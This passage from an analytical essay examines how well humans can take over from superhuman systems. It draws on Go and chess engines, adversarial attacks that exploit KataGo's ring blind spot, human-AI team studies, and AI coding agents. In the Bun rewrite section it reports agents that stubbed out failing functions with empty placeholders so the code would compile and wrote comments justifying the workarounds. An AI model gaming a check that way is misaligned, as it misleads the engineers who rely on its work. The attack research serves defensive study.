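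Moves near the top of an engine's list are often almost equally strong. A player with better general judgement would avoid bad moves but have little reason to prefer the engine's first choice to its second, whereas a player who remembers the engine's recommendations would prefer the first. I take this as moderate evidence for memory, though the share of top-five moves started higher and so had less room to rise.

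#### After the opponent leaves the line

Choi and colleagues found improvement in every pairing of age groups, with the largest when two young players met and the smallest between two older ones. If both players know the engine's line, they can follow it together for a long time, which would explain why the improvement was largest between young players. But young players also improved against older opponents, who presumably knew fewer of these lines and left them sooner.

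Shin, van Opheusden and colleagues tested the memorisation explanation in five ways, including by looking at different phases of the opening and at moves players made after their opponent had deviated. According to Beheim's summary, the group holds that players don't just copy engines blindly and that engines also improve human reasoning.

These tests address the right question, but a deviation doesn't always lead to a position the player hasn't studied. An engine shows the best reply to any move, so a professional can also prepare for likely deviations. The data also end at move 60. In the records that Choi and colleagues used for the corner patterns, the average game lasted about 215 moves (15.0 million moves in 70,000 games), so nearly three quarters of a typical game comes after move 60.

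Time limits make later moves harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, where they can't prepare. Players who memorize the opening may therefore play the middle of the game better simply because they have more time for it. To separate this effect from any improvement in skill, researchers would have to compare moves from before and after 2017 that players made with the same time left, starting from the first position that neither side could have prepared.

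Much of the measured improvement looks like better knowledge of openings. Such knowledge still has value, since knowing that a certain exchange in the corner is good can be a small piece of understanding. But the evidence that professionals now play better in unfamiliar positions is much weaker than the evidence that they play better openings.

### Soldiers without engines

South Korea's compulsory military service for young men created something close to an experiment. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) compared professionals who could use an engine with players in the army who couldn't. Bilalić and colleagues report that the players with access improved, while the soldiers showed no significant improvement.

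This supports the view that engines caused the gains, because the soldiers lived through the same years and could still hear about new fashions in play. But soldiers have less time for Go and fewer strong opponents, which could hold them back even if engines made no difference. A small group can also improve without the change reaching statistical significance. The result isn't evidence about loss of skill, because the soldiers had never relied on an engine and then lost access to it.

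AlphaGo's games were public from 2016, but professionals' play improved only when they could run an engine themselves. Shin, Kim and Kim, who analysed 1.3 million professional moves, also conclude that seeing the moves wasn't enough. They think Leela Zero helped because it showed the reasoning behind its moves as well.

A Go engine's display contains little explicit reasoning. According to Choi and colleagues, it typically shows three to five suggested moves, the chance of winning after each, and the five to ten moves likely to follow. The essayist Henrik Karlsson doubts that this display explains the players' improvement. A simpler possible explanation is that players with an engine can ask about any position, including those from their own last defeat, whereas AlphaGo's published games covered only the positions that arose in them. This would help players memorise as well as understand.

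### What engines replaced in training

Professionals used to study by replaying their games together and arguing about where they had gone wrong. Shin Jin-seo, the world number one in 2020, said in 2021 that this had become "almost meaningless", because the engine shows exactly how much each move hurt the player's position. In 2019 he had said that he looked at the engine's suggestions, checked other positions and used it to predict his opponents' openings. He called its help with his own play "limitless".

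Players depend on engines for training. If the engines disappeared, they would have to rebuild a way of studying that many of the younger ones hardly know. But this dependence hasn't stopped them from playing well without help. A player who checks the engine only after the game still makes every decision alone, then learns which ones were wrong.

Help during the game works differently. In the INSEAD experiment, chess players who saw the best move at a critical moment made more mistakes on the moves that followed. The experiment measured this effect within a single game. To measure a lasting loss of skill, researchers would have to let one group of learners ask an engine for moves whenever they liked, show another group the engine's analysis only after play, and test both groups without help months later.

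The evidence from chess goes back further. Choi and colleagues summarise a study by Gaessler and Piezunka, who used the fact that players in Western Europe could buy chess computers from 1977 and Soviet players only from 1989. Access to the machines improved results in ordinary tournaments, but only for players who were weaker than the machines. The computers served mainly as practice partners and weren't yet better than the best humans.

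Beheim notes that chess skill rose noticeably after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, especially among young players in the early 2000s, and that players have kept improving since. Experts in both chess and Go have now trained with superhuman engines for years without any visible decline in their unaided play. The records can't show what the same players would have achieved without engines, but a serious loss of skill would be hard to overlook.

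### Why standby operators are a different case

All of this evidence comes from people who constantly practise the skill. The 1,241 professionals in the study of move quality played an average of eight major games a year in that sample alone, and most surely played many more. They chose every move themselves, under pressure, with prize money at stake. Someone who supervises an automatic system and takes over once every few years gets none of this practice. The Go records therefore show that people can keep a skill while studying with an engine, but not what happens to that skill when the engine does the work for them.

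Professionals also have strong reasons to notice their own decline, because a player who can no longer play well without the engine starts losing, drops in the rankings and earns less. An operator whose skill has faded may not find out until they have to take over.

The positions also differ. As in chess, a Go player's preparation usually ends in a familiar, roughly level position, because both sides use patterns that engines rate as balanced. A human taking over from an engine might instead have to continue an attack that the engine began 80 moves earlier, with no explanation of the reasons for it. The pair Go game at Wuzhen came closer to a takeover, but it was a single game, and AlphaGo played its team's next move after every human move.

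Go professionals could still provide the missing evidence by playing on from matched positions, some chosen by engines and others by humans. If the professionals who have trained most with engines lost less in the engine-chosen positions than their colleagues did, even outside the openings they know by heart, their training would have prepared them for a handover.

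## Taking over when the engine is the one in error

In the handovers so far, the human took over at a point set by a coin flip, a rule or a researcher. But people would most need to take over when the engine goes wrong. The handover loss can then be negative. If the engine is about to make a losing mistake, its real expected score E(s) is close to 0, regardless of its own estimate, and a human who sees the danger may do much better. If the human takes over only after the mistake, though, they have to play on from the worse position.

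### Move 78

Lee Sedol lost the first three games of his match against AlphaGo. He played White in the fourth, on 13 March 2016. Hassabis (2016), DeepMind's chief executive, reports in his match log, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. Then Lee wedged a stone between two black ones with move 78. Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

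AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake. NPR's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances was around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply only at move 87. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

Suppose DeepMind had kept a professional ready to take over as soon as the estimate fell sharply. By then, at move 87, AlphaGo had played the faulty reply and three more moves (81, 83 and 85). The professional would have faced a bad position against one of the best players in the world, who kept his advantage against AlphaGo for another 93 moves.

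Taking over just before move 79 might have saved the game. Hassabis located the mistake at move 79, so a better reply to move 78 presumably existed, but the professional would have had to find it against a move that almost nobody expected. If AlphaGo's search had ignored move 78 as too unlikely, that would explain why AlphaGo did nothing to prevent it at move 77, but not why it answered badly once the stone was on the board.

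At the press conference, DeepMind's team said it wasn't sure yet what had happened either, according to The Korea Times (2017). IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, cancelled the next day's sightseeing so that the team could look for bugs. Silver called such faults "delusions", which Communications of the ACM describes as persistent holes in AlphaGo's evaluation. The programmers also told reporters that they weren't good enough at Go to test AlphaGo's weaknesses themselves. They could see its estimate but had no good way to check whether it was right.

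### A weakness that beginners don't share

One game can't show whether such a failure is repeatable, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports one that is. The researchers trained an attacking program in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched about 4,096 positions per move, a level at which the researchers estimate it is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 36 of 50 games.

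The attacker is otherwise a terrible player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it reached only a beginner's rank on a public Go server. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, a cycle that Elo ratings cannot represent.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo often misjudges whether a large group is in danger of capture when the group forms a closed ring. Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape was responsible by changing the colour of a few stones in a constructed position. This broke the ring without changing the score, the safety of any group or the best next moves, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

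People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, is an amateur player one level below the top amateur rank, according to the Financial Times. He studied the attacker's games, then played without computer help and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, the strongest available on the server at the time. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other top programs in the same way.

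This supports the idea that humans can see things a far stronger engine misses, but a computer found the weakness. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and analyse their games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their program did. Pelrine could understand and use it once he had seen it.

### Confident until the capture

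In the games it lost to the attacker, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then fell sharply, often one move before the attacker captured the ring.

Wang and colleagues describe one such game in detail. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. From move 74, the attacker took over 100 moves to surround a group of KataGo's stones. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the group and won by a huge margin, but after that nobody could have saved the game. The researchers say that the moves needed to save the group would have been trivial for any human at KataGo's usual level, and that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found them.

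The handover loss to a competent amateur was close to −1 just before that move, because the amateur would almost certainly have won and KataGo went on to lose. It rose to about 0 just after the move, because by then either would have lost.

An analysis of 25 lost games at each of two levels of search gives a rough measure of how late the engine's own warning comes. A Go expert on the team found KataGo's last chance to win and counted the moves from there to the fastest capture. The average was 6.4 moves with less search and 8.4 when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. If the engine's estimate collapses one move before the capture, it does so roughly five to seven moves too late. The delay can also be much longer, as in one of Pelrine's wins, where the program resigned 48 moves after it could no longer save its group.

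In some games the estimate swung wildly before it settled on a loss. A supervisor could treat such swings as a warning, but Wang and colleagues don't report whether the swings usually begin while the group can still be saved.

#### Asking the engine to check again

A suspicious supervisor could let the engine search for longer, which often helps. In ten positions where KataGo had one last chance to win, it always chose a wrong move when it searched 1,600 positions, but chose a winning move in eight when it searched 500,000. However, more search didn't reveal the traps set by the attacker trained against stronger opponents. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching a million positions per move. When they let it search a billion, it still chose a losing move in all five.

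A second engine isn't a reliable check either if it learned the same way. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. Those percentages are low, but the best humans almost never beat such programs.

The attacker's own estimates were better than KataGo's. They changed more slowly and were less confident. So a program can learn to warn of this failure earlier, but somebody has to discover the failure before a program can be trained to do so.

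### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with such rings, and later increased the share. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and it won again with a slightly different version of the same idea.

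*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. In one, an attacker searched for a weakness and the engine trained against the result, for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, and trained it from scratch. They then trained a new attacker against each resulting engine.

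| Engine | Attacker's wins at 4,096 positions per move | Attacker's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no repair | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023, ring positions in training | 47% | 18% at 100,000 |
| December 2023, same repair continued | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024, same repair continued | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
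| Vision transformer | not reported | 78% at 65,536 |

The numbers from 2023 to 2024 show that the repair hadn't removed KataGo's weakness after nearly a year and a half. Their rise doesn't show that the repair made KataGo worse, because a different attacker produced each number.

After nine rounds of training, the engine lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had trained with, but it failed against new ones, nearly all of which used another kind of ring. To a human, these rings differ only subtly and are about equally easy to defend against. The engine had to learn nearly every variation separately. A person who has understood the danger once can recognise it in a new shape, which is probably the best argument in the Go evidence for keeping a human involved.

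The nine rounds also made the engine weaker in ordinary play. The unrepaired KataGo beat the hardened version in 66% of games, a gap of about 115 Elo points.

The vision transformer failed in much the same way, so Tseng and colleagues conclude that KataGo's type of network isn't the cause. They suspect self-play training. An engine that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same misjudgement, so neither side learns to punish it.

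### Who would notice in time?

Tseng and colleagues call an engine human-robust if an all-knowing observer could never substantially improve its results by letting a human of ordinary skill make a few of its decisions. For an improvement to count, the human must make better decisions consistently and on purpose. None of the repaired engines meets this standard, because even an amateur can make the right decisions against these attacks virtually every time.

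The definition has the observer choose when the human takes over, because a human making that choice would need either to foresee the engine's failures, which Tseng and colleagues consider unrealistic in many cases, or to play better than the engine all the time. The managers in the simulated teams faced the same difficulty.

The evidence that humans can rescue KataGo is therefore much stronger than any evidence that they would do so in practice. Someone who watched only the engine's estimate would have had no reason to step in before it was too late, either in Lee's game or in most of KataGo's losses. To step in soon enough, a person would have to follow the game and judge for themselves which groups are safe, preferably before looking at the engine's estimate. They would then have to trust that judgment over a 99% win estimate from an engine that is normally right. Centaur players, who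 had the final say over every move, sometimes trusted the engine when they shouldn't have.

The two cases also differ in how much skill the human needs. Handling KataGo's rings takes attention more than talent. Move 78 impressed professional commentators, and a standby player might have needed to be nearly as good as Lee to answer it.

### How often engines fail, and what false alarms cost

Nobody seems to have measured how often a modern Go engine makes such a mistake in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues quote Wu's view that ring-shaped groups are normally very rare. Human opponents also rarely find anything to punish. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. But an engine that lost one game in a hundred would have an 82% chance of winning 20 in a row, and even one that lost one game in seven would have about a 5% chance.

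Game results also leave out mistakes that the opponent doesn't exploit. When two similar engines play each other, both may misjudge the same group without either gaining from it. A better count would require human experts to check a large random sample of engine games for groups whose safety the engine had misjudged.

False alarms are common, and Lee's match contained two examples. Google considered AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game just as unlikely for a human as Lee's move 78. A supervisor who distrusted very unusual moves would have vetoed it. In the fifth game, two days after AlphaGo's defeat, its move 48 looked to a commentator like another mistake of the same kind. Hassabis wrote that it could also have been a creative new move. AlphaGo won that game, so even if the move was a mistake, it wasn't decisive.

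If a human overrules the engine whenever they would have played something else, the human chooses every move, and the team plays exactly as well as the human alone. Going by Choi and colleagues' figures, losing the engine's advantage in the opening would lower a professional's chance of winning by about 26 percentage points.

A sensible supervisor would overrule only when the engine seems to be making a disastrous mistake. Let f be the share of games in which the engine makes a losing mistake that a human could prevent, and s the chance that the supervisor spots it in time. Let k be the number of unjustified overrides per game, and c the expected score that each one costs. Intervening helps on average if

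f × s > k × c

Suppose the supervisor spots nine in ten of these mistakes and an unjustified override lowers the chance of winning by 0.02, slightly more than a professional's average opening move does in Choi and colleagues' data. If the engine fails in one ordinary game in a hundred, the gain is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 per game. False alarms cancel that gain once they reach 0.009 / 0.02 = 0.45 per game, or just under one every two games. Against an opponent like Wang and colleagues' attacker, f is about 0.97, and the limit rises to 44 per game. A supervisor who raises a few false alarms per game would therefore do harm in ordinary play but help against the attacker.

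Apart from the 0.97, these numbers are guesses, and c especially varies a lot. A player who is far ahead can spend a move making a group safe and still win easily. Wang and colleagues saw something like this in an early, much weaker version of KataGo. At one stage of the attacker's training, its results improved against the stronger versions but got worse against this one. They suspect the weak version escaped because, when far ahead, it often played defensive moves that seemed unnecessary, much as human beginners do.

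A supervisor could copy this habit and insist on a safe move whenever the engine is far ahead and a large group looks at all doubtful. Against the attacker this would do KataGo little harm, because its lead was enormous until it lost the ring. AlphaGo was less far ahead at 70%, and an unnecessary defensive move there might have lost it the lead.

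## What chess and Go can show about other superhuman systems

An argument that runs from chess and Go to other superhuman systems needs four premises:

1. An optimizer, meaning a system that searches for whatever scores highest, rates a situation by what it is worth if the optimizer stays in control.
2. Some of the situations it chooses are hard for a weaker successor to continue from.
3. Training the optimizer to perform better doesn't remove those situations.
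4. The same holds outside games.

If all four are true, people who take over from such a system will sometimes inherit situations they can't manage, even though nobody meant them any harm.

### What the games support

The first premise is true of normal engines by design, because minimax and self-play both assume that an engine will make the later moves. The expector, which Hamade and colleagues built for weak partners, is an exception. It also searches for the highest score, but its score takes the partner's mistakes into account. So besides knowing that a system is a powerful optimizer, we have to know whose later decisions its score assumes.

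There is some direct evidence that engines leave people in positions that are hard to play. Weaker club players did worse after Stockfish's best move than after a move meant for humans, and top grandmasters at first missed most of AlphaZero's moves. Both experiments used selected positions, so they show that such positions exist but not how common they are.

A stronger engine isn't always a better partner. In simulated teams, Leela was a worse partner for a weak player than the much weaker tree agent. But Maia, which is also weaker than Leela, did far worse than Leela in the same role, so strength clearly helps up to a point. The games don't show whether engines leave their partners harder positions as they improve.

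Even if an optimizer ignores its successor, the successor may be better off with its choice than with an average situation. Suppose that every option has one value for the optimizer and another for the human, both in standard deviations above the average option. Suppose also that the values follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ. If the optimizer picks the best of n options for itself and gains m(n) on average, then

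human's gain = ρ × m(n)

human's shortfall = (1 − ρ) × m(n)

where the shortfall is how much more the human would have gained if somebody had picked the best option for them. With ρ = 0.6, this gives:

| Options searched | Optimizer's gain | Human's gain | Human's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.30 |

A more thorough search leaves the human better off, but it also widens the gap between the result they get and the best one they could have had. In this model, the human does worse than with an average option only if ρ is negative. It was negative in the worked example, where the engine preferred whichever of positions A and B was worse for the human.

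ρ is surely positive over all legal chess moves, because obvious blunders are bad for everyone. It may be much lower among an engine's top few candidates, which exclude such blunders. The four premises do not specify ρ, although it largely determines how much the argument matters.

### Where a game is a poor model

In some ways chess is an unusually harsh test. A player has to move even when every move does harm, may not ask for help, and faces an opponent who punishes mistakes. Someone who takes over from a machine elsewhere may have no opponent and can often call a colleague or consult another AI. They may also be able to retreat to something simpler, such as last month's version of a program. If the retreat is worth R, and the human recognises when to use it, then

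handover loss = E(s) − max(H(s), R)

In position A, which has six forced moves, being able to switch to a quiet position worth 0.5 would cut the loss from 0.74 to 0.50.

The chance to retreat is probably the most important of these differences, but people can't count on having it. If an optimizer's score assumes that it stays in control, keeping a fallback for its successor doesn't raise that score, so the optimizer may remove the fallback to save money. Help from another AI is also limited, because the second system may share the first one's blind spot, as some other Go programs partly shared KataGo's.

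Other differences mean that games understate how hard it can be to take over from a machine. Both players can see the whole chessboard, which never holds more than 32 pieces. Much of what goes on in a company or a computer network is out of sight, so a person taking over first has to find out what the machine has been doing, perhaps while things change faster than anyone can read. Browne could miss a win, study the ending and try again within weeks, but someone who takes over a chemical plant in an emergency may get no second attempt. Without anything like a tablebase, it may be unclear even afterwards whether the person made a mistake or inherited a hopeless situation.

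Ciancarini and Pareschi note that few fields combine formal rules, experienced humans, superhuman machines and decisions whose quality outsiders can check. They suggest extending the test bed to chess variants with hidden information, different rules or unfamiliar starting positions. Researchers could use these variants to study one difference at a time, for example by repeating a handover experiment with part of the board covered.

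### Methods and roles that might carry over

Hamade and colleagues write that their paper doesn't directly address other fields, though they consider several of their ideas fairly general. They regard the tree agent as very specific to chess, and the expector as difficult to run where actions vary continuously, as in steering a car. The two ideas they think could transfer are the expector's short-term prediction and the attuned agent's training alongside a partner of the intended skill.

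Both ideas need a good model of the weaker partner. Chess has one because servers stored an enormous number of amateur games. Few other fields will have comparable records, because emergency takeovers are rare. A wrong model can be worse than none, as the tests with a weakened Stockfish showed. Blunder potential is a cruder substitute. A system could avoid situations where most available actions are serious mistakes without knowing anything about the person who might take over.

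Ciancarini and Pareschi focus more on what people will do. They describe a "dynamic complementarity boundary" between tasks where a human–AI team beats its stronger member and tasks where that member does at least as well alone. The boundary moves with the relative skill of human and machine, how they divide tasks, how their interaction is designed, and who has the final say. As engines improved, human judgement about single moves stopped adding much. Ciancarini and Pareschi think people can then add value by setting objectives, coordinating tools and handling exceptions instead.

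This fits the tournament records, in which chess skill stopped predicting who won centaur games while experience with engines still did. But they added the boundary afterwards as an interpretation and didn't classify their 84 studies by it, so their results can't show where it lies in any other field.

A person can set objectives without being able to carry them out, but handling exceptions often means taking over late and in a bad position. Someone who handles only exceptions, like a standby operator, needs a skill they rarely practise.

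Some people reject generalising from games to other work. In *Gwern about centaurs*, avturchin (2018) quoted Gwern's verdict on chess centaurs and his estimate that centaurs in Go had lasted a year at best. The post's title extended this to a general claim that no useful combination of human and machine would last more than ten years. The commenter norswap objected that one can't easily generalise from games with limited options and full information to everything people do. Gwern later replied that Cowen and Kasparov had made the same generalisation when its message was optimistic.

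That is a fair complaint about Cowen and Kasparov, but it doesn't answer norswap. If chess was too narrow to support their optimism, it is also too narrow to support a general law in the other direction, so better evidence has to come from other fields.

### Human–AI teams outside games

The meta-analysis that Ciancarini and Pareschi cite, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 106 experiments that had measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments appeared in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 results. Vaccaro and colleagues express these as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

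| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
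| The same, in tasks of creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

In over 95% of these teams, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. They cite experiments in which an AI was right 73% of the time, both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying bird pictures. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the teams 69%, so the AI did better alone. On the bird pictures, people alone were right 81% of the time and the teams 90%.

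Synergy in the simulated chess teams similarly disappeared as Leela's advantage over Maia grew. The loss from adding a weaker human therefore occurs outside chess too, but not in every case, because the results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. Comparing a team with the better of two measured scores also puts the team at a slight disadvantage, since the higher score is more likely to include some luck.

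Studies that compare human-AI teams only with unaided humans report more favorable results. In the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 121 of 140 evaluations reported positive findings compared with human-only practice, on outcomes that included efficiency and user acceptance as well as performance. At most, these findings show augmentation, meaning that humans do better with AI than without it.

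In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed all 74 papers and argue that participants had little chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

| Condition | Average synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
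|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Only the negative result for explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero. None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so the differences may have other causes, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge.

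Their idea is plausible, since Browne improved after one failure and Pelrine learned to beat KataGo by studying its defeats. But someone who supervises a reliable machine seldom sees it fail, and so gets little of the feedback that might help. These averages also don't measure a handover loss, because in nearly all the experiments the human decided with the AI's help and didn't have to carry on without it.

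### Engineers who inherit code from AI agents

Software comes closer to a real handover, because programmers constantly take over work that someone else began. Increasingly, they take over from coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change programs largely on their own. The case is relevant even if coding agents aren't better programmers than people, because they already write code faster than anyone can read it.

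*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme example. Sumner created Bun, a popular tool for running and building JavaScript programs, and now works for Anthropic, the AI company that bought Bun and makes the Claude models. In May 2026 he used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He estimates that a small team would have needed a year. At the peak, the Claude agents wrote about 1,300 lines per minute. The change added over a million lines, so a person checking 500 lines an hour would need over 2,000 hours, about a working year, to review it.

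Sumner planned for the engineers who would have to maintain the result, in effect choosing position B. He had the agents stay close to the old code so that the team would recognise the new version, and left improvements for later. Code that made fuller use of Rust might have been better in itself but would have been less familiar.

An early failure shows what can happen when the goal given to a system ignores the needs of whoever takes over its work. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, the agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. They also began to write long comments justifying these workarounds. He told the agents that reviewed the code to reject them, and the problem stopped within hours. Ciancarini and Pareschi expect people to keep doing this kind of supervision. However, Sumner had spent a year writing the first version of Bun, and a supervisor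 without that experience might not have noticed the problem.

Nobody could have read all the code at that speed, so Sumner relied on tests with about a million checks and on separate copies of Claude that looked for faults in each change. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust these tests with a million new lines when they had missed so many bugs in the old ones. Kelley created Zig, so he is not neutral, but it is a good question. A partial answer is that Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that affected the old version. Neither the tests nor the compiler can check whether a person understands the code well enough to change it.

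In July, Willison (2026) found signs that the Rust version was already running on millions of devices as part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Bun's latest official release still dated from May, before the switch to Rust, so the team could go back to that version. Going back will get harder with every feature that exists only in the Rust version.

The need to manage without the original author is also real. According to Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the model that Sumner had used was unavailable for a time because of US export controls. Other models could presumably have replaced it, but an engineering team can't control such an interruption.

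#### Is agent-written code harder to continue from?

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, ran something close to the matched comparison that the chess evidence lacks. They took programming tasks from real projects, removed the contents of some functions and had an agent write new contents. They kept only versions that passed the same tests as the human original. An agent then attempted a further task, starting from either the agent's version or the human one.

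Four AI models and four collections of tasks gave 16 comparisons between starting from agent code and starting from human code. Agents that started from agent code solved fewer of the further tasks in 12 comparisons, more in three, and the same number in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points. In the 454 cases where only one starting point led to success, it was the human code 64% of the time. Standard measures of complexity generally didn't explain the difference. The clearest signs were subtle changes in how the code checked its input and handled errors.

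This differs somewhat from chess. A position that Leela chooses is good for Leela, but the agents' code was a worse starting point even for agents, so the problem can't be only that the ideas are too hard for a weaker successor to understand. A likely reason is that a chess score depends on everything that happens until the end of the game, whereas a programming task ends when the tests pass. The first premise then fails, because the agent's score doesn't depend on whether the agent or anyone else continues the work, but successors still inherit code that is harder to work with.

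If that is the reason, developers could reduce the problem by also scoring agents on how easily later changes succeed. This wouldn't be enough in chess, where the score already covers the whole game. Hamade and colleagues had to bring in the weaker partner as well.

The experiment may exaggerate the difference. The human code came from public projects that the models may have seen in training, and the tests for the further tasks were originally meant for that code. The four models are also older than the one that ported Bun. Patel and colleagues left out human successors because including them would have meant recruiting many developers.

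The evidence on human successors is less direct. Developers in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described accepting code because it worked, before they could explain it or change it safely. The study calls this "comprehension debt". Some sent bugs back to an agent to fix, then reran the tests. This keeps the software working, but the team becomes more dependent on the agent and understands the code no better.

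*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) reports that agents do only about 17% of the maintenance on files they created, and humans do most of it. Those files also get fewer and smaller changes than files written by people. The code may be stable, but according to the study, developers may also be avoiding code they find hard to understand, and some of the files may not be in active use.

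A direct test would repeat Patel and colleagues' comparison using human developers for the further task, some with an AI assistant and some without. If the unaided developers did much worse with agent code than with human code, but the assisted developers did equally well with both, a team using the assistant would discover the handover loss only when the assistant was unavailable.
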